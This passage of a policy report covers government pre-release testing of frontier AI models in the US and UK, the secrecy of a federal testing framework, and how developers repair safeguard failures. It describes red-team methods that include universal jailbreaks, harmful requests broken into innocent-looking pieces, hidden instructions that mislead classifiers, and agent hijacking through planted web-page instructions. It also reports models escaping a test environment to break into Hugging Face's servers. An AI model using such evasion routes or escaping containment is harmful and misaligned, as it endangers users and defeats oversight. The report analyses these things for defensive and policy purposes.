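If this account is accurate, the framework is narrower than the order. The order covers any model whose cyber capabilities pass the threshold, while the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. There is a practical reason to treat open models differently, since a developer can't restrict a model to trusted partners once it is published. But for the same reason, a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. A company can add a classifier to its own service or withdraw the service, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Daily Signal's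 *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Protect Democracy had already sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act when CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret. The group asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the rules for granting access to models. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

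The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it didn't lead to the release of the main documents. By early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined in a letter to give the group key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order gives officials no power to approve releases, and when they forced a suspension in June, they used a different law. Protect Democracy's complaint therefore goes further than the public evidence when it describes a government that is "deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom". Its claims about secrecy are better supported, because it quotes a White House official who accepted that the framework is unclassified.

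### Limits on what CAISI publishes

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

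Members of both parties objected. Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June supporting the NSA's role but asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported block on model assessments. Khanna was also concerned that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI to study both in its AI Action Plan.

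NIST's list of publications includes several CAISI items from after June, so the Associated Press's stronger claim in November, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, is too broad. They include an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, an entry on its successor GLM-5.3, a joint exercise with UK AISI, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027.

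The list includes no recent assessment of an American model. The joint exercise with UK AISI covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Readers of CAISI's work can therefore learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not about those of the American models that CAISI tests before release. Part of this imbalance predates the June instruction. The agreements with developers always provided for confidential results, and the list includes only one earlier report on a pre-deployment test, also carried out with the British.

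The Associated Press also reported a change in whom CAISI's staff answer to. Two former officials said the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

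Two anonymous sources are limited evidence, and they described what officials had asked staff to do. Neither described the White House changing a finding. But the informality itself makes it harder to find out whether someone softened or delayed a finding, because a formal change would normally leave a document that Congress could request and name an official responsible for what happens to a report. This would matter less if CAISI still published its assessments of American models, because outside researchers could compare its conclusions with their own.

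### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The strongest reason to keep findings secret is that they can guide attackers. If testers publish a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it, anyone can use it. Criminals can use even a bare score to decide which model is worth stealing or tricking. Publishing the tasks would spoil the benchmark, and some tasks might reveal what the NSA knows about flaws in widely used software.

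Defenders of the administration's approach have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House has argued for keeping parts of the evaluation confidential.

Critics accept part of the case for secrecy. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." Protect Democracy makes the same distinction in its lawsuit. Publishing the length of a review, the list of participants or the rules for choosing partners would not help anyone attack a computer.

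Without that information, outsiders can't check the officials' work. The NSA might set the threshold so high that dangerous models escape review, or so low that it burdens harmless ones. Officials might also be lenient with companies they like and delay others. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable AI rules, wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee the programme without seeing its terms, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify.

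Supporters of lighter regulation are unhappy too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, according to Fortune.

Secrecy may even weaken the scheme itself, which depends on companies choosing to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

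Protect Democracy also points to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. By the end of August, both OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of the incident. Outside researchers working on that failure don't know whether the government's framework tests for it. The published accounts described an attack that was over, whereas a test before release may uncover a weakness that is still open. That is a reason to delay publication, but not to withhold the findings permanently.

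The administration's fullest public reply came from the White House official who announced the framework in August. The official said of unclassified matters that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was claiming that the government may withhold the document, but didn't identify any harm that publishing it would do. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons. The case for secrecy is therefore strong for the benchmark tasks and unfixed weaknesses, but much weaker for the procedure.

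### The British route

UK AISI is also part of a civilian department, and it reaches security officials mainly through working relationships. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. The institute would also draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

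Personal ties also help, such as former interim director Adam Beaumont's background at GCHQ. The institute is close to ministers too, and in November its directors wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham.

The US and UK share some findings, as when CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their cyber defence agencies cooperate separately. On 15 July, the day after GOLD EAGLE's launch, the NSA, CISA and the NCSC issued guidance with Dutch and Japanese agencies on how to disclose software vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

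UK AISI still publishes findings about American models, as it did with Mythos and Astra, which is the clearest difference between the British and American routes. It has also reported on its own failure to contain models during tests. It did not need to publish working attacks to do either.

This record weakens the argument that national security rules out public reports. But the institute may still tell the NCSC or ministers things it leaves out of its reports, and readers can't know how much. Its reports also depend on access that companies can withdraw, so it has a reason to avoid surprising them.

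### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Sometimes the developer is the first to find a problem. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government before they told the public.

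The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA had already urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency saw no immediate threat either.

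In this case the findings reached officials without a government tester finding anything, because two companies recognised what their models had done and chose to report it. Their announcement also shows a middle course between full publication and silence. The public learned that the problem exists and what to switch to, and a second government confirmed it, but the method stayed secret. It may not stay secret for long, because two competitors found weaknesses separately. Another developer with a similar model could find them too, and might not tell the government first.

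## How findings reach developers and what they fix

When CAISI or UK AISI finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, the testers report it to the developer, who tries to repair it and may let them attack the repaired version. When NIST announced the first American agreements in 2024, it said its institute would work closely with UK AISI to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. UK AISI says such work helps governments learn more about the risks of AI and helps leading developers make their systems more secure.

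### From report to retest

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the company's routine for a reported jailbreak as reproduce, mitigate and retest.

A tester's report has to contain enough detail for the developer's engineers to repeat the attack, so OpenAI asked the private companies that tested GPT-6 Astra to submit records of their attacks. The engineers run the attack on their own copy of the system to see whether it works reliably and which defence failed. They also check how much an attacker would gain from it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak produced prohibited answers to several different requests, then tried the serious jailbreaks on long hacking tasks.

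The repair depends on which defence failed. Engineers may retrain a classifier, change the product's code or correct how the system applies a policy. They then repeat the attack.

OpenAI published figures for one such cycle, on a universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Sol's success rate was 83.6% without the jailbreak and 83.0% with the jailbreak and no blocking, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the rate under the jailbreak fell to 10.0%. After further mitigations it fell to 0%, a result that covers only this attack.

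Testers see much more of the defences than a real attacker would. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The developer sees the attacks, and the public gets a summary when the model is released. OpenAI keeps details that could help attackers in an internal report.

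Government testers and developers don't follow a fixed timetable. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), its staff met UK AISI staff about once a week while they worked together in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact with its government partners during critical phases. By September 2026, OpenAI had a round-the-clock programme for responding to new findings and was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Without such a system, a tester and a developer can agree that an attack works but disagree about how urgent it is.

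### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. Early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked. The team later attacked the version OpenAI released.

The team found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into.

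CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other security measures would block any attempt to exploit them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

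The case is good evidence for the value of CAISI's mix of skills, because a team that knew only conventional software security might have reported the flaws as two harmless bugs, and a team that knew only AI might have missed them altogether. It is weaker evidence for the value of testing before release, since CAISI had early access but found the flaws in a product people were already using.

The account of the repair also comes from OpenAI, and it doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. NIST has endorsed it in general terms, citing it and Anthropic's post as descriptions of "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work.

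### Weekly rounds on biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse was slower and involved many more fixes. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI did not tie the work to either launch, and thinks such continuing work can be more valuable than a single test before release.

To help UK AISI look for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions, and internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. OpenAI could also switch off individual safeguards so that the testers could attack one part at a time. It disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts so that bans would not keep interrupting the work. As results came in, OpenAI built new test set-ups based on them.

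UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to extra training for its classifiers. UK AISI had also found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, partly by hand and partly with automated attacks. OpenAI kept these and used them to measure whether later versions of the monitors were better.

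One group of weaknesses came from the way OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material enter or leave the system without reaching the moderation classifier. A test of the model alone would have missed these weaknesses.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker who did the same would probably lose their account before finishing.

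That reassurance depends on the account bans, which were off during the tests. A determined attacker might spread the harmful work over several accounts so that none looks suspicious enough to ban. A year later, OpenAI included this tactic among the threats it considered for Astra.

### The tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Over the same period, both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company uses to spot and prevent jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them several early versions, and they tested the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued the work afterward.

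Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. The testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it as they faced stronger defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether they were getting closer even when an attempt failed.

The testers found that hidden instructions could mislead the classifiers, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. They also found ways to disguise a harmful request or break it into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering in response.

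One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that evaded the usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. A patch for that one attack would have been quicker, but a small variation could probably have got round it.

Anthropic was still working on at least one fix when it published its account in September 2025. The testers had built an automated system that could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards.

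Anthropic's post doesn't specify which institute found which weakness, how long the repairs took, or how often the attacks worked before and after. It is reasonable evidence that the findings led to real changes, since both governments directed readers to it, but it doesn't show how much safer the models became.

### GPT-5.5 and a fix that UK AISI could not check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) reports that both institutes tested the model before release. Each received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch, plus another that refused fewer cyber requests.

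In UK AISI's tests, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had never completed it. CAISI found that the model did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding software flaws. Because of the model's advanced abilities, OpenAI added protections against using it to run large-scale automated searches for software flaws or to combine several exploits into one attack.

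UK AISI also tested the cyber safeguards. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request on a list from OpenAI. The jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges in which the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards and gave UK AISI a version to check. Because of a configuration problem in that version, UK AISI had still not been able to verify whether the final set-up worked when OpenAI released the model.

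Press reports of UK AISI's own statement are consistent with this. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute found the jailbreak worked on all the requests OpenAI had provided, and The Decoder reported that the institute couldn't verify the final version.

The system card doesn't identify the updates. OpenAI's defences at the time included trained refusals, a two-stage monitor that could block answers, and action against suspicious accounts. The updates may have affected any of them. OpenAI may also have repeated UK AISI's attack, but the card doesn't report a result.

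It does report that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak that outside experts had found in separate tests. This is encouraging, but the British jailbreak might have worked differently, so the result can't replace the missing check.

Six hours is also a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need, because UK AISI's team is unusually skilled. A criminal might take much longer or give up, but if one succeeded and shared the method, others could use it.

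### Why jailbreaks come back

A software flaw usually has a specific cause that a programmer can find and correct, such as a missing check in the code. The programmer adds the check, repeats the attack and sees it fail. The repair may be incomplete, or a later change may undo it.

During training, a model learns which requests to refuse from examples of harmful and acceptable ones, and a classifier learns to tell them apart in the same way. No set of examples covers every way to phrase a harmful request. Further training can teach the system to recognise a reported attack and others that resemble it, but an attack that looks different enough may still get through.

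UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

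Four private companies had also been attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. UK AISI's forecast is a better guide than those fixes to what attackers will find, because it also covers jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet.

The ChatGPT Agent attack combined both kinds of weakness. OpenAI could close the two software flaws, which was probably enough to break the chain, but the hijacking method that CAISI added to them exploits a weakness in how models treat the text they read. OpenAI was still reducing that weakness more than a year later. In its tests of attacks that hide instructions in outside material, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. This cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18, but about one attempt in 480 still gets through, so someone who can plant instructions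 on thousands of web pages could still succeed.

Developers can at least check that old jailbreaks no longer work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran attacks from earlier testing periods and tried systematic variations on them. None produced a successful exploit on OpenAI's benchmark.

OpenAI also tested how often the models refused a fixed set of known types of attack without help from classifiers. The refusal rate rose from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra on high-risk biological requests, and from 59.0% to 91.5% on cyber requests. These figures somewhat exaggerate the progress, because OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to beat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks.

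Safeguards that block more harmful requests also tend to block more harmless ones, a drawback most software repairs don't have. This is especially true in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The company acknowledged that this would cause friction for legitimate users, and it let them retry a request on a less capable model. A developer can therefore have a commercial reason to make a repair narrow, even though a broad one would stop more variations of the attack.

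For these reasons, the time a skilled team needs to find the next jailbreak is a better measure of a model's safety than the number the developer has fixed, which is a poor one. UK AISI found it harder to attack OpenAI's biological safeguards over the summer of 2025, but its attacks on GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards often took only hours, even after several rounds of repairs. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects were different and the testers had another year of experience when they attacked GPT-5.6.

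### What can keep a finding from the developer

All of these repairs depended on the testers being free to show the developer what they found. Executive Order 14409 doesn't guarantee that freedom for the NSA's classified tests of cyber capabilities. The White House's published text directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reads this as permission to share the assessments. The order doesn't specify when sharing would be inappropriate.

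It also sets no deadline for sending a result to the developer or for the developer's reply. The government's voluntary framework may fill these gaps, but Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the details were still confidential after officials finalised it.

The lack of a deadline could matter a great deal because the order gives officials at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. That is enough time for about four rounds of testing and repair at the weekly pace of UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025. If officials send their first result on day 29, the developer won't have time for even one round unless it delays the release.

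Classification also makes it harder for the company to fix what testers find. People normally need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information, and they have to read and store it on approved premises and systems. Many of the engineers who would make the fix probably have no clearance, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. Even engineers with a clearance can't copy a classified example into the company's ordinary training data.

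How much detail a developer needs depends on the finding. If the NSA decides that a model has passed its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the developer can limit who gets access without knowing which tasks the model solved. But to fix a jailbreak, engineers need to know how the attack worked. If they are told only that the safeguards failed, without an example, they have to repeat the search for the weakness from the beginning.

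There are good security reasons for the limits, even when officials trust the developer. Every extra reader of a working attack makes a leak more likely, and the tests themselves may contain secrets. An official who marks a model's answer about a weapon as correct confirms that the method works, so graded answers could be more dangerous than the answers alone.

Officials can still help developers fix a problem without sharing every detail. They could describe the general type of failure in an unclassified note, or give the full details to a few cleared employees who then guide their colleagues. Anthropic has worked on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, and with the Energy Department's laboratories. The government contributed its knowledge of the field, and Anthropic contributed its technical skill. Anthropic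 thought the early results showed the arrangement was working.

Officials could also keep the tasks secret, test the repaired model themselves and report only whether it passed. Engineers would learn less from each round of testing and would probably need more rounds. But a pass would be more convincing than one on a test the engineers had already seen, because they could not have tailored the repair to the tasks.

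## Which mitigations are agreed before release

Besides fixing reported jailbreaks, a developer can reduce risk by changing what a model will answer, who may use it and when it comes out. Each of these changes has drawbacks for honest users or the developer, so there is room to negotiate. In 2026 OpenAI used nearly all of these measures on two models. The US government asked for a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 in June, while the limits on GPT-6 Astra in September appear to have been OpenAI's own choice.

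### Limits on what the model will do

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the most basic safeguard, and it works even where no other system is monitoring the model. However, the model may also refuse harmless requests. In a biology test by OpenAI, GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1% of the most serious requests but wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused only about 1%, but its rate of safe responses was also lower, at 94.3%. Astra responded safely to 99.8% and wrongly refused about 2%, according to OpenAI, so better training can reduce both kinds of mistake.

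Classifiers can catch harmful requests and answers that this training misses. OpenAI runs them in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive subjects and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works. If these classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to continue. These checks take computing power, delay some answers, block some legitimate work and still miss some cases. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 caught about 95% of high-risk biology cases and 81% of cyber cases.

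A developer can soften a block by offering an answer from a weaker model. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry blocked prompts on a weaker model. This gives honest users some help while giving attackers less than the best model could. But it also denies security professionals the stronger model on questions that need it. The weaker model may also be dangerous. OpenAI gave its "High" cyber rating even to Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model.

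Monitoring accounts over time helps against people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. OpenAI can respond by watching an account more closely, tightening its limits, or suspending or banning it. With Astra, it added a stricter mode for accounts it considers risky, in which the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. This spares other users the extra refusals. These measures reduce privacy and penalise some users by mistake, and OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool". Companies that build products on its models can label each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

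A different monitor deals with harm that no user asked for. It checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is going beyond its instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI applied it to all of Astra's public work with tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra may do damage before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from other companies' software, it can send an alert but can't stop the task.

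### Limits on who gets the model and when

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and they give the developer some basis for trusting a user with riskier abilities. They also take applicants' time and reduce their privacy. A criminal may still steal a verified account. OpenAI considered this threat for Astra, so it requires individuals in its programme for defenders to switch on extra account security.

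Such programmes exist because someone repairing a flaw may need a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. If vetted defenders can get help producing one separately, the developer can make the public version stricter without stopping the defenders' work. The main weakness is that vetting may admit an attacker or exclude a capable volunteer who has no employer to vouch for them.

Releasing a model to trusted partners first gives some defenders a head start and lets the developer learn how the safeguards affect real work, but everyone else, including most defenders, has to wait. A few companies that want to keep their access also won't try everything that millions of public users will, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the public release will be safe.

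Delaying release is the only measure here that prevents all public misuse of a model, but it does so only while the delay lasts. Meanwhile, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead, and defenders go without a useful tool. The benefit shrinks if a competitor releases a similar model during the delay. Delay also doesn't protect anyone from the developer's own use of the model, as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing showed.

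### What a stricter classifier costs

An example shows why developers hesitate to make classifiers as strict as possible. Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the developer can choose a strict or a loose setting.

The example's error rates come from SecureBio's tests of biological safeguards, as reported by OpenAI. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. The example uses Astra's figures for the strict setting and Sol's for the loose one.

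| Result per million requests | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 83 | 66 |
| Harmful requests missed | 17 | 34 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 46,995 | 9,999 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped | 567 | 151 |

The strict setting misses half as many harmful requests, but it blocks about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,200 for each extra harmful request it stops. Because harmful requests are so rare, nearly every block is a mistake under either setting. Most people would accept the extra blocks to prevent an epidemic but not a prank, so whether they are worth it depends on what the missed requests could lead to.

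Strictness matters more when an attack takes several steps. If an attacker needs five harmful requests in a row to get through, and each succeeds independently, the attack's chance of success is about 1 in 230 under the loose setting (0.338^5) and 1 in 6,800 under the strict one (0.171^5). A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because a prompt that works once will probably work at every step. This is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task.

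A second check can reduce the number of harmless requests that a strict classifier blocks. Suppose it runs only on the requests that the strict classifier flags, and that it correctly confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The combined system would then miss about 21 harmful requests and block about 2,350 harmless ones, both fewer than under the loose setting. The second check is slower and more expensive, but it would run on only about 47,000 requests, less than 5% of the total. OpenAI's two-stage system works on the same principle.

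Real figures would differ because SecureBio's questions were all about biology, and a classifier would make far fewer mistakes on requests for recipes or holiday plans. The example also treats the borrowed rates as two settings of one classifier, when they come from two models with all their safeguards.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

By late June 2026, OpenAI had been briefing the government on GPT-5.6 for about a month. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

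The White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director's office both asked OpenAI to stagger the launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

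Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met Altman the same day. Quartz, citing Axios, reported that Lutnick wanted to verify that agencies across the government had examined and approved the model. A source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had suspended earlier that month.

OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) publicly described "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI simply notified officials. Altman's memo said that officials approved the companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported a third account, also from OpenAI, that it shared names and the government gave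 feedback. All three accounts could be accurate if OpenAI treated negative feedback as a veto.

OpenAI went along with the process but objected to government control of access becoming "the long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the best route to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Altman's memo called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model".

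OpenAI chose some of the precautions itself, however. In its post, it said it was phasing the release because tests can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. It had also built the classifiers and account controls before the preview began. On the public evidence, officials added only the short list and their say over who was on it.

Outside tests gave mixed support for such a tight restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which was already public. But Irregular, a private security lab, found Sol's hacking ability equal to GPT-5.5's or only slightly stronger. In OpenAI's own tests on well-protected software, Sol found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack. Officials have not published any stronger evidence they may have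 from classified tests.

### What changed before the general release

Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later. Axios had reported that day, citing a source familiar with the situation, that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies."

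This correctly states the law under Executive Order 14409, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of customers getting access one by one, with government approval. A developer can have the legal right to release a model and still believe it needs an official's agreement.

CAISI ran additional tests before the release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to the same source. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted the remarks but did not list the changes.

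OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and the full card on 9 July. The full card's summary added a point about a "more conservative approach" and the tenfold increase in blocked cyber activity. This may describe a change made during the preview, or safeguards that were already running when the preview began.

The July card also added two access rules. Individuals in the defenders' programme would need extra account security to keep using the models with the strongest cyber abilities, and OpenAI was taking further steps to restrict high-risk organisations and countries. OpenAI did not attribute these rules to anyone, though officials worried about foreign attackers might well have asked for them.

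Other evidence suggests less change. OpenAI's monitors caught 81.6% of difficult cyber cases in the June card and 80.6% in the July one, and the biology results were identical. The June card already included the repair that cut the success rate of OpenAI's best automated jailbreak from 10% to zero, so the repair came before the preview. Details of the private testers' work and UK AISI's appeared only in July, but the private testers had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, before the preview opened.

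CAISI's part is the hardest to assess. The GPT-5.5 card had a section on CAISI's cyber tests, but the cyber section of the July card includes outside results only from Irregular and UK AISI. The public can therefore tell that officials tested the model further and that OpenAI made changes, but not which finding led to which change. The extra tests may mainly have reassured officials about safeguards that OpenAI had already built.

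### The terms of the GPT-6 Astra release

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. On a new test of building attacks from flaws disclosed in the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's first response was to delay some of its work. It had paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It then held back certain larger training runs for future versions until 28 August while it strengthened the security around them. In its 1 September update, OpenAI said it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to test protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

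OpenAI then released Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes the first stage as limited to businesses. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get access over the next few days, a much shorter wait than the 13 days between the preview and general release of GPT-5.6.

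The public version of Astra can review code for security problems and write patches. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI at first limited these abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, which is for organisations and individuals whose identity and work OpenAI has checked.

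In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a network's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI also uses a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests to check that Daybreak Blue still blocks activity outside the programme's purpose, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of these.

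These figures show that OpenAI restricted Astra's abilities but left them in the model that the public uses. An attacker with a good enough jailbreak or a stolen Daybreak account could still use much of that skill. Astra's danger to the public therefore depends on how well the safeguards and vetting work.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It warned that they might interrupt honest users during long tasks, and even during some work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, it rated them only High and gave them the GPT-5.6 safeguards. The company's own rating thus largely determined how strict the safeguards would be.

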